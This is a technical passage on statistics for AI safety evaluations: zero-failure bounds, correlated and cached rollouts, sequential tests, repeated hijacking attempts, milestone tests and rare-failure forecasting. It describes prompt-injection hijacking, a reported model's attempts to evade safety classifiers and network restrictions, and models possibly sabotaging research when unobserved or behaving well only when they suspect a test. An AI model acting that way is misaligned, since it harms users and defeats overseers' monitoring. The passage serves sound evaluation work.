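When an evaluation finds no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, which reveals nothing about how high the failure rate could be. The evaluator can instead ask which failure rates would have made a clean result unlikely. If every rollout fails independently with probability p, then n rollouts are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that probability drops to 5%:

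(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who reported operations without complications, and limited it to samples larger than 30. For 100 clean rollouts, the exact bound is 2.95% and the shortcut gives 3%. For ten, they are 25.9% and 30%.

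*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) uses the 25.9% figure to criticise a common rule that lets an agent act unattended after ten clean approvals. The paper points out that 25.9% is not the probability that the next action fails. That probability would be 1/12, or 8.3%, if every failure rate from 0 to 100% had seemed equally likely beforehand.

Upper bounds can also mislead in later calculations, according to *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. Suppose a planner tests for 20 kinds of failure, gets 300 clean rollouts for each and adds up the bounds of about 1%. The total is about 20%, although no failures were observed. The paper recommends stating what was known beforehand and using the full range of uncertainty. But outsiders may doubt the developer's prior opinion, so a safety evaluation report should give the bound as well.

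The table shows how many independent rollouts support a 95% upper bound at each failure rate.

| Upper bound | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |

One failure raises the requirement from about 3/p to about 4.7/p. The larger number comes from adding the probability of exactly one failure to the left side of the equation:

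(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

### Counting rollouts or scenarios

Suppose an agent always fails in 1% of possible scenarios and never fails in the rest. An evaluator draws 20 scenarios at random and runs each one 500 times. The probability that none of the 20 is a failing scenario is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. In that case, all 10,000 rollouts are clean and the formula gives an upper bound of 0.03%, although the agent fails in 1% of scenarios.

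The 0.03% bound is correct for the 20 scenarios on the list. It also holds if their failure rates differ, provided each has the same number of independent rollouts. The formula assumes that all the scenarios have the same rate, which is when a clean result is most likely for a given average failure rate. Unequal rates therefore make the bound more conservative.

If every scenario either always or never fails, the 499 extra rollouts of each scenario add no information about the failure rate on new scenarios. They help if failures are spread more evenly across scenarios, but a clean result cannot show whether they are, so the evaluator can safely count only the 20 scenarios, which gives a bound of 13.9%. To support a bound of 1% on new scenarios, the evaluator needs 299 randomly drawn scenarios, with at least one rollout each and no failures.

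Agents may rarely fail the same scenario on every run. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, gave agents write access to simulated business databases and compared each database before and after the run to find unauthorised changes. In 2,128 runs of nine models, no model damaged the database in every run of a task. Khurdi reserved three of the models to confirm the findings and tested each on 20 tasks, giving 60 model-task pairs. Five pairs caused damage, but none did so in every run. Treating the 60 pairs as independent gives an upper bound of 4.9% on the share that always fail. Among pairs that cause damage at all, the bound is 45.1%, because there were only five. Using the 656 runs of these models as the sample size would have given a misleading bound of 0.5%. Khurdi designed the tasks to cause damage some of the time, so another set of tasks could contain more that always fail.

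For a single task, an evaluator needs repeated runs. Claude Opus 4.6 damaged the database in 5 of 32 runs of one task. If its true failure rate is 5/32, four runs are more likely than not to all be clean, and it takes 18 runs to reduce the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. But the 95% interval for the rate extends down to 5.3%, and at that rate it would take about 55 runs.

The benchmark *ClawsBench* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.48 between runs of the same task, so it clusters its intervals by task. If every run is clean, clustering no longer works, and the evaluator has to use the number of tasks in the zero-failure formula.

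### Copies in a clean result

Copied rollouts do not tighten either bound. In the earlier example of five passes, four of them from a cache, the agent produced only 100 of the 500 clean rollouts in the log, so the log supports a bound of about 3% instead of 0.6%.

Rollouts that share only an opening can be just as misleading. The agent with two folders leaks in 20% of rollouts overall, but never after it opens the summary. There is a 50% chance that the cache stores that choice, in which case a thousand freshly sampled continuations will all be clean. The formula would then give a failure rate below 0.3%.

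### What a clean test suite shows

Kaur (2026) applied the zero-failure arithmetic to public test suites in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Red-team evaluations are attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, in this case mostly with single prompts, but the formulas are the same for rollouts. Kaur calls a clean result from a model whose true harm rate is too high a "false certification". At a true rate of 0.1%, the probability of false certification is 73% with the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT and 59% with the 520 prompts of AdvBench.

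Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should shift belief between two particular failure rates, an elevated rate p₁ and an acceptable rate p₀. The likelihood ratio divides the probability of a clean result under the elevated rate by its probability under the acceptable one:

Λ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 means that the result favours neither rate. To bring the ratio down to a chosen threshold τ, the evaluation needs

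n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)], or about −ln τ/(p₁ − p₀)

With 520 prompts, an elevated rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the elevated one from 50% to 44%. The next table gives the number of clean trials needed when the acceptable rate is half the elevated one.

| Factor by which the odds shift toward the acceptable rate | 1% or 0.5% | 0.1% or 0.05% | 0.01% or 0.005% |
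|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The right factor depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and both rates seem equally likely at the start, the odds need to shift by a factor of 100 to justify release.

Showing that one failure rate is more likely than another is a different standard from setting an upper bound. With 2,995 clean trials, the upper bound is 0.1%, but the odds that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% increase only by a factor of about 4.5. A clean result would be fairly surprising at either rate, with a probability of 22% if the rate is 0.05% and 5% if it is 0.1%.

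Kaur finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. Suppose an evaluator runs 520 prompts to choose between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. A clean result multiplies the odds of the lower rate by about 14. Because the higher rate would produce about five failures on average, a single failure also favours the lower rate, but only by a factor of about 7. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure favours the higher rate by a factor of 1.5, while a clean result favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3. The two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.69/n, or 0.13% with 520 prompts, and the lower rate is half that. A confirmed failure also proves that the model is capable of the behaviour, and no clean result can rule that capability out.

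Kaur then audited eight suites, with 250 to 2,100 prompts each. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to keep false certification below 5% at a true harm rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed at 0.1%. Kaur assumed the harm rates, so the calculations differ between suites only in the number of prompts. XSTest measures whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The audit therefore shows what tests of these sizes could support if their trials were independent, but it provides little evidence about the quality of any suite.

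### Are the trials independent?

Kaur's formulas assume approximately independent trials, but Kaur acknowledges that real suites often violate this assumption because developers write many prompts from a few templates. Suppose the 520 prompts form 52 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between prompts in the same family. At a true failure rate of 1%, 520 independent prompts would give a clean result with probability 0.5%. The correlation reduces the effective number of prompts to 274, and using that number in the formula raises the probability to 6.4%.

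Kaur warns that this substitution is only approximate and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own failure rate drawn from a beta distribution. For the same example, the model gives 2.6%, so the substitution's figure was too high here. Both methods require a value for the correlation. The evaluator cannot estimate it from a clean result, because the outcomes do not vary, and has to take it from an earlier evaluation with failures or assume a cautious value.

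Some reports do not make clear what they count as a trial. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. A user receives only one response, and readers cannot calculate the failure rate per response from the published figures.

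Adaptive testing raises the same problem. If a tester sends an agent 100 messages and bases each one on the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial.

### Rerunning, stopping and extending

Rerunning an evaluation until no rollout fails has the same effect as reporting the best of several seeds. An agent that fails in 1% of rollouts has a 5% chance of completing 299 rollouts without a failure, but a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten 299-rollout evaluations.

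Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied how many clean tests are needed to bound a failure rate, after one of them took part in discussions about a nuclear reactor's shutdown software. The operator wanted 99% confidence that the software failed in fewer than one in a thousand demands, which takes 4,603 tests without a failure. They observe that software put through this series of tests often enough will eventually pass, whatever its true failure rate.

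A rule that waits for a clean streak has the same weakness. In Taneja and Weber's system, an agent can act unattended once it has enough approved actions in a row, and a rejection resets the count to zero. Ruling out a 5% failure rate takes a streak of 59. An agent that fails exactly 5% of the time would reach this streak after 392 approvals on average. Taneja and Weber present that number as the burden their rule imposes, but it also means that an agent the rule is supposed to hold back will eventually qualify if it keeps running. They add that a human approved every action in the streak, so the record may not reflect how the agent behaves unattended.

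Stopping early does no harm if the evaluation has been clean from its first rollout. For the bound to fall below a true rate of 1%, the first 299 rollouts must all be clean, and the chance of that is 5% however often the evaluator checks. But an evaluator who plans 299 rollouts and extends the run to 473 after one failure gives an agent with a true rate of 1% a second chance to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing to 7.6%. A further extension to 628 after a second failure raises it to 9.3%. The figures for one and two failures in the first table therefore apply only if the evaluator chose the number of rollouts in advance.

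Littlewood and Wright propose a rule for how many tests software must pass after a failure has been repaired. They start by treating all failure rates as equally likely and update with every test. If the reactor software fails on its 1,000th test, it must pass another 5,635, but only 2,033 more if it fails on its 4,602nd. The rule assumes that the repair introduces no new fault, which is hard to justify for a language agent because retraining may change its behaviour in any scenario. An evaluator who rejects this assumption should not count the earlier clean rollouts, but the earlier failure is still a reason to require more than the original number.

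Valid sequential methods let an evaluator check the results at any time, including after failures. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), which tests agents that play games with hidden information, uses confidence sequences. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each observation, with at least a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. An ordinary interval's guarantee holds only for one sample size, chosen beforehand.

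*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes a related method that works like a bet. A bettor starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that an agent's failure rate is at least 1%. Each clean rollout multiplies the bettor's money by 0.995/0.99, and each failure halves it. If the hypothesis is true, these bets do not make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore stop as soon as the bettor has $20 and conclude that the failure rate is below 1%. This takes 595 clean rollouts, plus about 138 more for each failure.

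The ordinary zero-failure test corresponds to a riskier bet, in which the bettor stakes everything on each rollout being clean. The bettor reaches $20 after 299 clean rollouts but loses it all at the first failure. Both bets require new rollouts, because a bet on a cached copy would pay out on a result that is already known.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) applies such bets to audits in which the auditor chooses each new test based on earlier results. In some of the experiments, about 20 observations were enough to establish that a system had a weakness. In simulations, less capable auditors with a fixed testing plan often passed systems that had a weakness, so Zhou and colleagues warn against treating a pass from a weak audit as proof of robustness. An auditor also cannot estimate the average failure rate from scenarios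 selected because they looked difficult.

### When 30,000 rollouts cost too much

Many evaluators cannot afford the larger numbers of rollouts in these tables. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that 21,730 rollouts for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents on several benchmarks, cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. At that price, the total would be about $550 for 299 rollouts, $5,500 for 2,995 and $55,000 for 29,956. Some agents are far more expensive, and one pass through the GAIA benchmark with a leading model can cost $2,829. A claim about new scenarios also requires someone to write thousands of them, which could cost more than running them.

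Testing alone can rarely show that a failure rate is very low. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, part of the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate with such tests. But evaluators can still report a useful bound from a smaller evaluation, such as "No failures in 60 independently drawn scenarios, so the failure rate is below 4.9% with 95% confidence". Kaur notes that laboratories already have the data they need to report such bounds.

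A more revealing test can also replace a large number of rollouts. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign does not succeed, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of nine. Getting the same increase from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 clean trials if the unsafe model failed on 0.1% of them and the acceptable one on 0.05%. A campaign that succeeded against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.5. To learn how often a campaign succeeds against unsafe models, the evaluator has to run it on a model known to have the harmful behaviour. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the results.

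Other safeguards can also reduce the amount of testing needed. The reactor software only needed a failure rate below 0.1% because the plant had further defences, including a simple backup system that did not depend on software.

### What more rollouts leave unchanged

More rollouts reduce sampling error, but they cannot make a test resemble real use. Kaur lists three conditions for inferring safety from a test: the sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent those in deployment, and good performance must extend beyond the particular prompts or scenarios tested. So far, this section has covered only sample size.

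To examine the second condition, Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful prompts, with 9,089 real user queries. By one measure of shared wording, similarity averaged 0.18 among the benchmark prompts and 0.057 between them and the real queries. The benchmarks therefore do not represent ordinary use, but their designers wanted them to resemble attacks, and Kaur had no large collection of real attacks for comparison.

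If the test contains the right kinds of scenarios in the wrong proportions, the evaluator can adjust the bound. Bishop and Povyakalo's *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* addresses this problem for protection systems. Suppose 10% of an agent's test scenarios involve customer data, compared with 50% of its real tasks. If 3,000 randomly drawn scenarios are clean, the upper bound on the failure rate for the test mix is 0.1%. In the worst case, all the failures involve customer data, which is five times as common in real use, so the bound there is 0.5%. If the test had left out customer data entirely, no number of clean rollouts would bound the failure rate for those tasks.

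Clean results can also depend on whether the agent recognises a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no sabotage when they asked four models to help with simulated AI safety research. They caution that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident of escaping detection or when some other trigger occurs. One of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. If an agent behaves well because it suspects a test, more rollouts of that test will also be clean.

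The scoring can also miss failures. Souly and colleagues used a language model to flag possible sabotage, then reviewed a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand and found only false alarms. They had difficulty tuning the grader because they had no confirmed sabotage to test it on. If a grader catches only half of all failures, 2,995 clean verdicts put the rate of detected failures below 0.1% and the true failure rate below 0.2%. This correction requires knowing what share of failures the grader catches.

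## Claims about repeated attempts and long tasks

A failure rate describes one rollout, but an agent in use may meet the same situation hundreds of times. If it fails with probability p on each of k independent attempts, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At a failure rate of 2% per attempt, the chance of at least one failure in 25 attempts is 40%. Even after 299 clean rollouts, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1% per rollout, which still allows a 22% chance of a failure in 25 attempts. Keeping that chance below 1% requires a failure rate below 0.04%, and supporting that bound takes about 7,450 clean rollouts.

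The formula needs the failure rate of the situation that repeats, and an average over scenarios can be a poor substitute. In the earlier example, one scenario in ten fails with probability 0.2 and the others never fail, for an average of 2%. The risk from 25 attempts depends on where they fall:

| Where the 25 attempts fall | Chance of at least one failure | Expected number of failures |
|---|---|---|
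| All on one randomly chosen scenario | 10% | 0.5 |
| Each on a new randomly chosen scenario | 40% | 0.5 |
| All on a risky scenario | 99.6% | 5 |

The first two rows have the same expected number of failures, but in the first row they are clustered. The last row applies to an attacker who has found a weak spot and keeps returning to it. The 2% average is consistent with all three rows, so a report should also give the rate for each scenario and say how attempts are likely to be distributed in use.

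Applying the formula to each scenario's observed failure rate introduces another error. With five independent rollouts per scenario, about a third of the risky scenarios show no failures, so they would count as perfectly safe. The estimate for the first row would average 6.7% instead of 10%. The pass@k formula, applied to failures instead of successes, avoids this bias, but it needs at least as many rollouts of each scenario as there are attempts in the claim.

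Over enough rollouts, some failures are almost certain, and the expected number of failures becomes more useful than the chance of at least one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company caught occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and, less often, attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service. The share of monitored completions with such behaviour was below 0.01%, so a million completions could contain up to about 100 detected cases. The rate per rollout may be higher, because a rollout can contain many completions. If a rollout contained 50 completions, each with an independent 0.01% chance of such an act, about 0.5% of rollouts would include one.

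### Hijacking tests with repeated attempts

In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a website, to make it carry out a harmful task. An attacker who fails can often easily try again. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measures how much this helps against an agent based on a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model from October 2024. It covers five harmful tasks, ranging from emailing an untrusted recipient a harmless message to stealing and deleting the user's files for ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% after 25 attempts at each attack.

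If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, nearly all would have succeeded by the 25th. Only 80% did, which suggests that some attacks almost always fail while others work most of the time. The 57% average alone is not enough to calculate the 80% figure. CAISI also found that success rates differed widely between the five tasks, with a low rate for data theft, one of the more damaging. An average over tasks can therefore hide which harms a persistent attacker is likely to cause.

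Real attackers also learn from their failures. Repeating a known attack measures the effect of persistence but not of adapting to the target. In a separate test, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI developed new attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used to develop it.

Attackers can also make many attempts. CAISI helped analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 hijacking attempts against 13 leading models. Even a success rate of 0.01% would have produced about 25 successful attacks.

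Some developers now publish attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a test of the model operating a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking on. Without additional safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate at 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. These rates do not describe the newest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, describes that model as the company's most robust to date on an external benchmark of such attacks.

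Figures for the older Claude Opus 4.5 show that the risk can differ from the simple formula's estimate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives three results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The table compares them with two simple models.

| Attempts | Reported success | If every target has a 4.7% rate | If 63% of targets have a 7.5% rate and the rest never fail |
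|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The model with two groups of targets is fitted to the first and last results, so only the middle row tests it. It fits that row well, but that does not prove that 37% of targets are immune. If 0.02% of attempts on those targets succeeded, the overall success rate at 100 attempts would be 63.7%, hardly distinguishable from the 63% expected if they were immune. At 10,000 attempts, the rate would be 95%, compared with 63% if they were immune.

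### How copied attempts flatten the curve

If a response cache had answered CAISI's repeated attempts, each set of 25 would have consisted of one real attempt and 24 copies, and the average success rate would have stayed at 57%. A fixed seed could have had the same effect. If the attempts on Opus 4.6 also repeated identical attacks, copied responses would have kept its success rate at 17.8% through the 200th attempt. Either result would wrongly suggest that repeating an attack does not help the attacker.

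A response cache distorts the results less if the attacker changes the text on each attempt, because the cache can then supply responses only for the steps before the agent reads the attack.

A flat line at zero is harder to interpret, because the curve looks the same whether the agent is safe or the harness replayed one cached failure. If 200 independent attempts at a single scenario all fail, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is 1.5%, but if they are 200 copies of one attempt, the bound is 95%. A developer who publishes such a curve should therefore report how the harness produced fresh attempts.

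### Tasks with several milestones

An agent can often retry a failed step, so one rollout of a long task can contain many attempts. These retries complicate tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources and setting up its own infrastructure. Agents rarely complete the whole task, so evaluators sometimes divide it into milestones and run the agent from a prepared state at the start of each one.

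Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, ask what an agent's failure in every run of such a test shows about a campaign of many attempts. Their main example has four milestones, with ten runs at each. An attempt is one try at one milestone, so an agent that fails at the third milestone has used three attempts.

If the agent passes each milestone with probability p, all 40 independent runs fail with probability (1 − p)⁴⁰. This probability is 2.5% when p is 8.8%, so 8.8% is an upper bound on p with 97.5% confidence. The probability of passing all four milestones in a row is then at most 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. The milestones may differ in difficulty, but unequal pass rates that make the 40 failures equally likely give a smaller product.

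How quickly the risk grows with further attempts depends on what a failure erases. Suppose every failure sends the agent back to the beginning. It then needs four successes in a row, and B attempts offer B − 3 places where such a run could begin. The chance of completing the task is at most

(B − 3) × 0.088⁴

which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. This count includes some impossible starting places, since a new run can begin only at the start of the campaign or right after a failure. A computer-assisted calculation of the exact risk raises the limit to 185.

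If the agent instead keeps its progress, any four successes are enough, however many failures come between them. At a rate of 8.8%, the chance of completing the task is about 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven. The same 40 clean runs therefore support the 1% bound only up to ten attempts. In 169 attempts, an agent with these rates would almost certainly complete the task.

| What a failed attempt erases | Attempts for which the 1% bound holds |
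|---|---|
| All progress | 169, or 185 by the computer-assisted calculation |
| Progress since a checkpoint after the second milestone | 20 |
| Nothing | 10 |

The middle row applies the paper's general counting formula to the same record. The gap widens for stricter claims. To show with 97.5% confidence that an agent has at most a 0.01% chance of completing a four-milestone task in a million attempts, an evaluator needs about 1,200 clean runs if failures erase all progress and about 16 million if they erase none.

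Which case applies depends on the environment where the agent will work. An agent that can save files and read its old notes may keep most of its progress, while one that gets locked out of an account may have to start again. The clean runs cannot show which case applies, because each stops at a single milestone.

A response cache can also easily spoil milestone tests, because every run from a prepared state opens with the same request. If nine of the ten runs at each milestone were copies, the evaluator would have four independent failures instead of 40. The calculation would then allow a success rate of 60% at each milestone and a 13% chance of completing the task in the first four attempts. The evaluator could not establish a 1% bound even for a single attempt at the whole task.

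### From prepared states to deployment

The bounds assume that, whatever happened earlier in a real campaign, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than its chance from the prepared state. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and the test does not check it. It fails if the agent learns from its mistakes, or if it reaches a milestone with useful information that the evaluators left out of the prepared state. The calculation also excludes routes that skip a milestone.

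Successes at different milestones may share a cause, so a cap on the average success rate is not enough to justify multiplying the rates together. Suppose 8.8% of target networks are so badly protected that every attempt succeeds, and every attempt on the other networks fails. If each test run uses a newly chosen network, the agent passes each milestone 8.8% of the time. A real campaign stays on one network, so the agent has an 8.8% chance of completing all four milestones in its first four attempts, compared with 0.006% from multiplication.

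Some evidence suggests that this matters in practice. The paper cites a 2024 analysis by Højmark and colleagues, who reported that estimates from milestones can understate how often agents complete whole tasks. The 40 failures in the example come from a 2024 evaluation of Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues present their bounds as conditional on the model's assumptions. The figures illustrate how much the reset rule matters, but they should not reassure anyone about current agents.

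### Failure rates too low to sample directly

Ordinary sampling becomes impractical for very rare failures. Kaur calculates that if the elevated failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the acceptable rate is half that, even 100,000 trials without a failure shift the odds between the two rates by less than a factor of two. Evaluators can assess lower rates only with additional information or stronger assumptions.

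Importance sampling makes failures more common and then corrects for the change. The evaluator draws n rollouts from an altered agent and computes

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ P(rollout)/Q(rollout)

where the sum covers only the rollouts that failed. P is a rollout's probability under the real agent, and Q is its probability under the altered one. If the environment reacts to both agents in the same way, its probabilities cancel, and the evaluator needs only the token probabilities.

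Suppose an agent leaks data only if it picks one wording, which has probability 0.01%. The evaluator raises that probability to 50%, so each leak counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, of a failure. A thousand rollouts then give an estimate of the leak rate with a standard error of about 3% of its value. Direct sampling would need about ten million rollouts for the same precision.

This works only if the altered agent can fail in every way the real one can, and does so often enough for the failures to appear in the sample. If the real agent also leaks by a second route with probability 0.03%, but the altered agent almost never takes that route, the evaluator will probably report 0.01% when the true rate is 0.04%. The standard error would still be small, because it is calculated only from the sampled rollouts.

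Long rollouts also cause difficulty because the weight P/Q is the product of all the tokens' probability ratios. Suppose the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 1,000 tokens, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of about 3.2. A rollout one standard deviation above the median would count about 24 times as much as the median one, so a few rollouts could dominate the estimate. An evaluator can limit this by altering only a few important decisions, such as whether to open a sensitive file, but must know in advance which decisions matter.

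Multilevel splitting leaves the agent unchanged and divides the path to failure into stages. The evaluator runs the agent from the start, saves the state of each rollout that reaches the first stage, and continues from each saved state several times with fresh sampling. The continuations that reach the second stage provide the starting points for the next round. The estimated failure rate is the product of the fractions of rollouts that advance at each stage.

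If an agent fails only after advancing through three stages, with a 5% chance of advancing at each, it fails in 0.0125% of rollouts. With 1,200 full rollouts, there is an 86% chance of seeing no failures. The evaluator could instead run 400 rollouts from the start, 400 from the first stage and 400 from the second, with about 20 advancing each time. If the continuations were independent, the estimate's standard error would be about 38% of the true rate, and direct sampling would need about 56,000 rollouts to be as precise.

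Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that milestone tests also multiply conditional probabilities. Splitting has the advantage that the agent reaches each starting state by itself, so the evaluator does not have to assume that a prepared state resembles a real one. But continuations from the same saved state share a history, so the real standard error is larger than 38%. Splitting also requires stages on the way to the failure. If an agent sometimes leaks data without passing through any of them, that route remains as hard to sample as before.

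### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

A third approach uses measurable rates to predict rates too small to measure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the chance that a prompt produces a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. The highest elicitation probability in a collection usually rises as the number of prompts grows, and they found that it often does so in a regular way.

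For an elicitation probability p, they compute the score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and plot the highest scores against the logarithm of the number of prompts needed to find one that high. Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, predicts a nearly straight line for a broad class of distributions. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

For example, suppose the fitted line gives a highest elicitation probability of one in a million among 100 prompts and one in 10,000 among 1,000 prompts. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the highest probability is about 0.2% among 10,000 prompts and 1.7% among 100,000.

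Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using several Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. They measured 100 to 1,000 prompts and predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The new method is clearly better, but an average error this large could still change a decision about whether to release a model.

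They also predicted the chance that a model answering each of many prompts once would give the harmful answer at least once. This chance can be high even if no single prompt is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 0.005% chance of producing the harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is about 99%.

The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts the model receives in use. This would be false if attackers adapted to the model or customers found new uses for it. The ten highest scores must also lie far enough into the tail for the straight line to hold, and a few unusual prompts can change its slope. The experiments covered collections up to a thousand times as large as the test, so a forecast for billions of requests assumes the line continues well beyond the range anyone has checked.

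Applying this to agents would take a lot of computation. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of a particular answer directly from the model's token probabilities. For a rollout with tool calls, an evaluator would usually have to estimate each scenario's failure rate from repeated runs. Jones and colleagues tried repeated sampling with Claude 3.5 Haiku, drawing at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts. Their forecasts of whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50% were right 75% of the time. To reduce the amount of sampling, they suggest importance sampling, or stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to rank among the ten highest.

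Copied answers would make the extrapolation impossible. If all 100 answers to a prompt are the same, its observed elicitation probability is either 0 or 1, and the score ψ is infinite in both cases. The line depends on small differences between prompts, such as one failure in 100 answers versus five, and only independent samples can measure them.

Jones and colleagues propose continuing the measurements after release. The developer could use new prompts from real use to check whether the highest probabilities still follow the line, and revise the forecast before the predicted failures occur.
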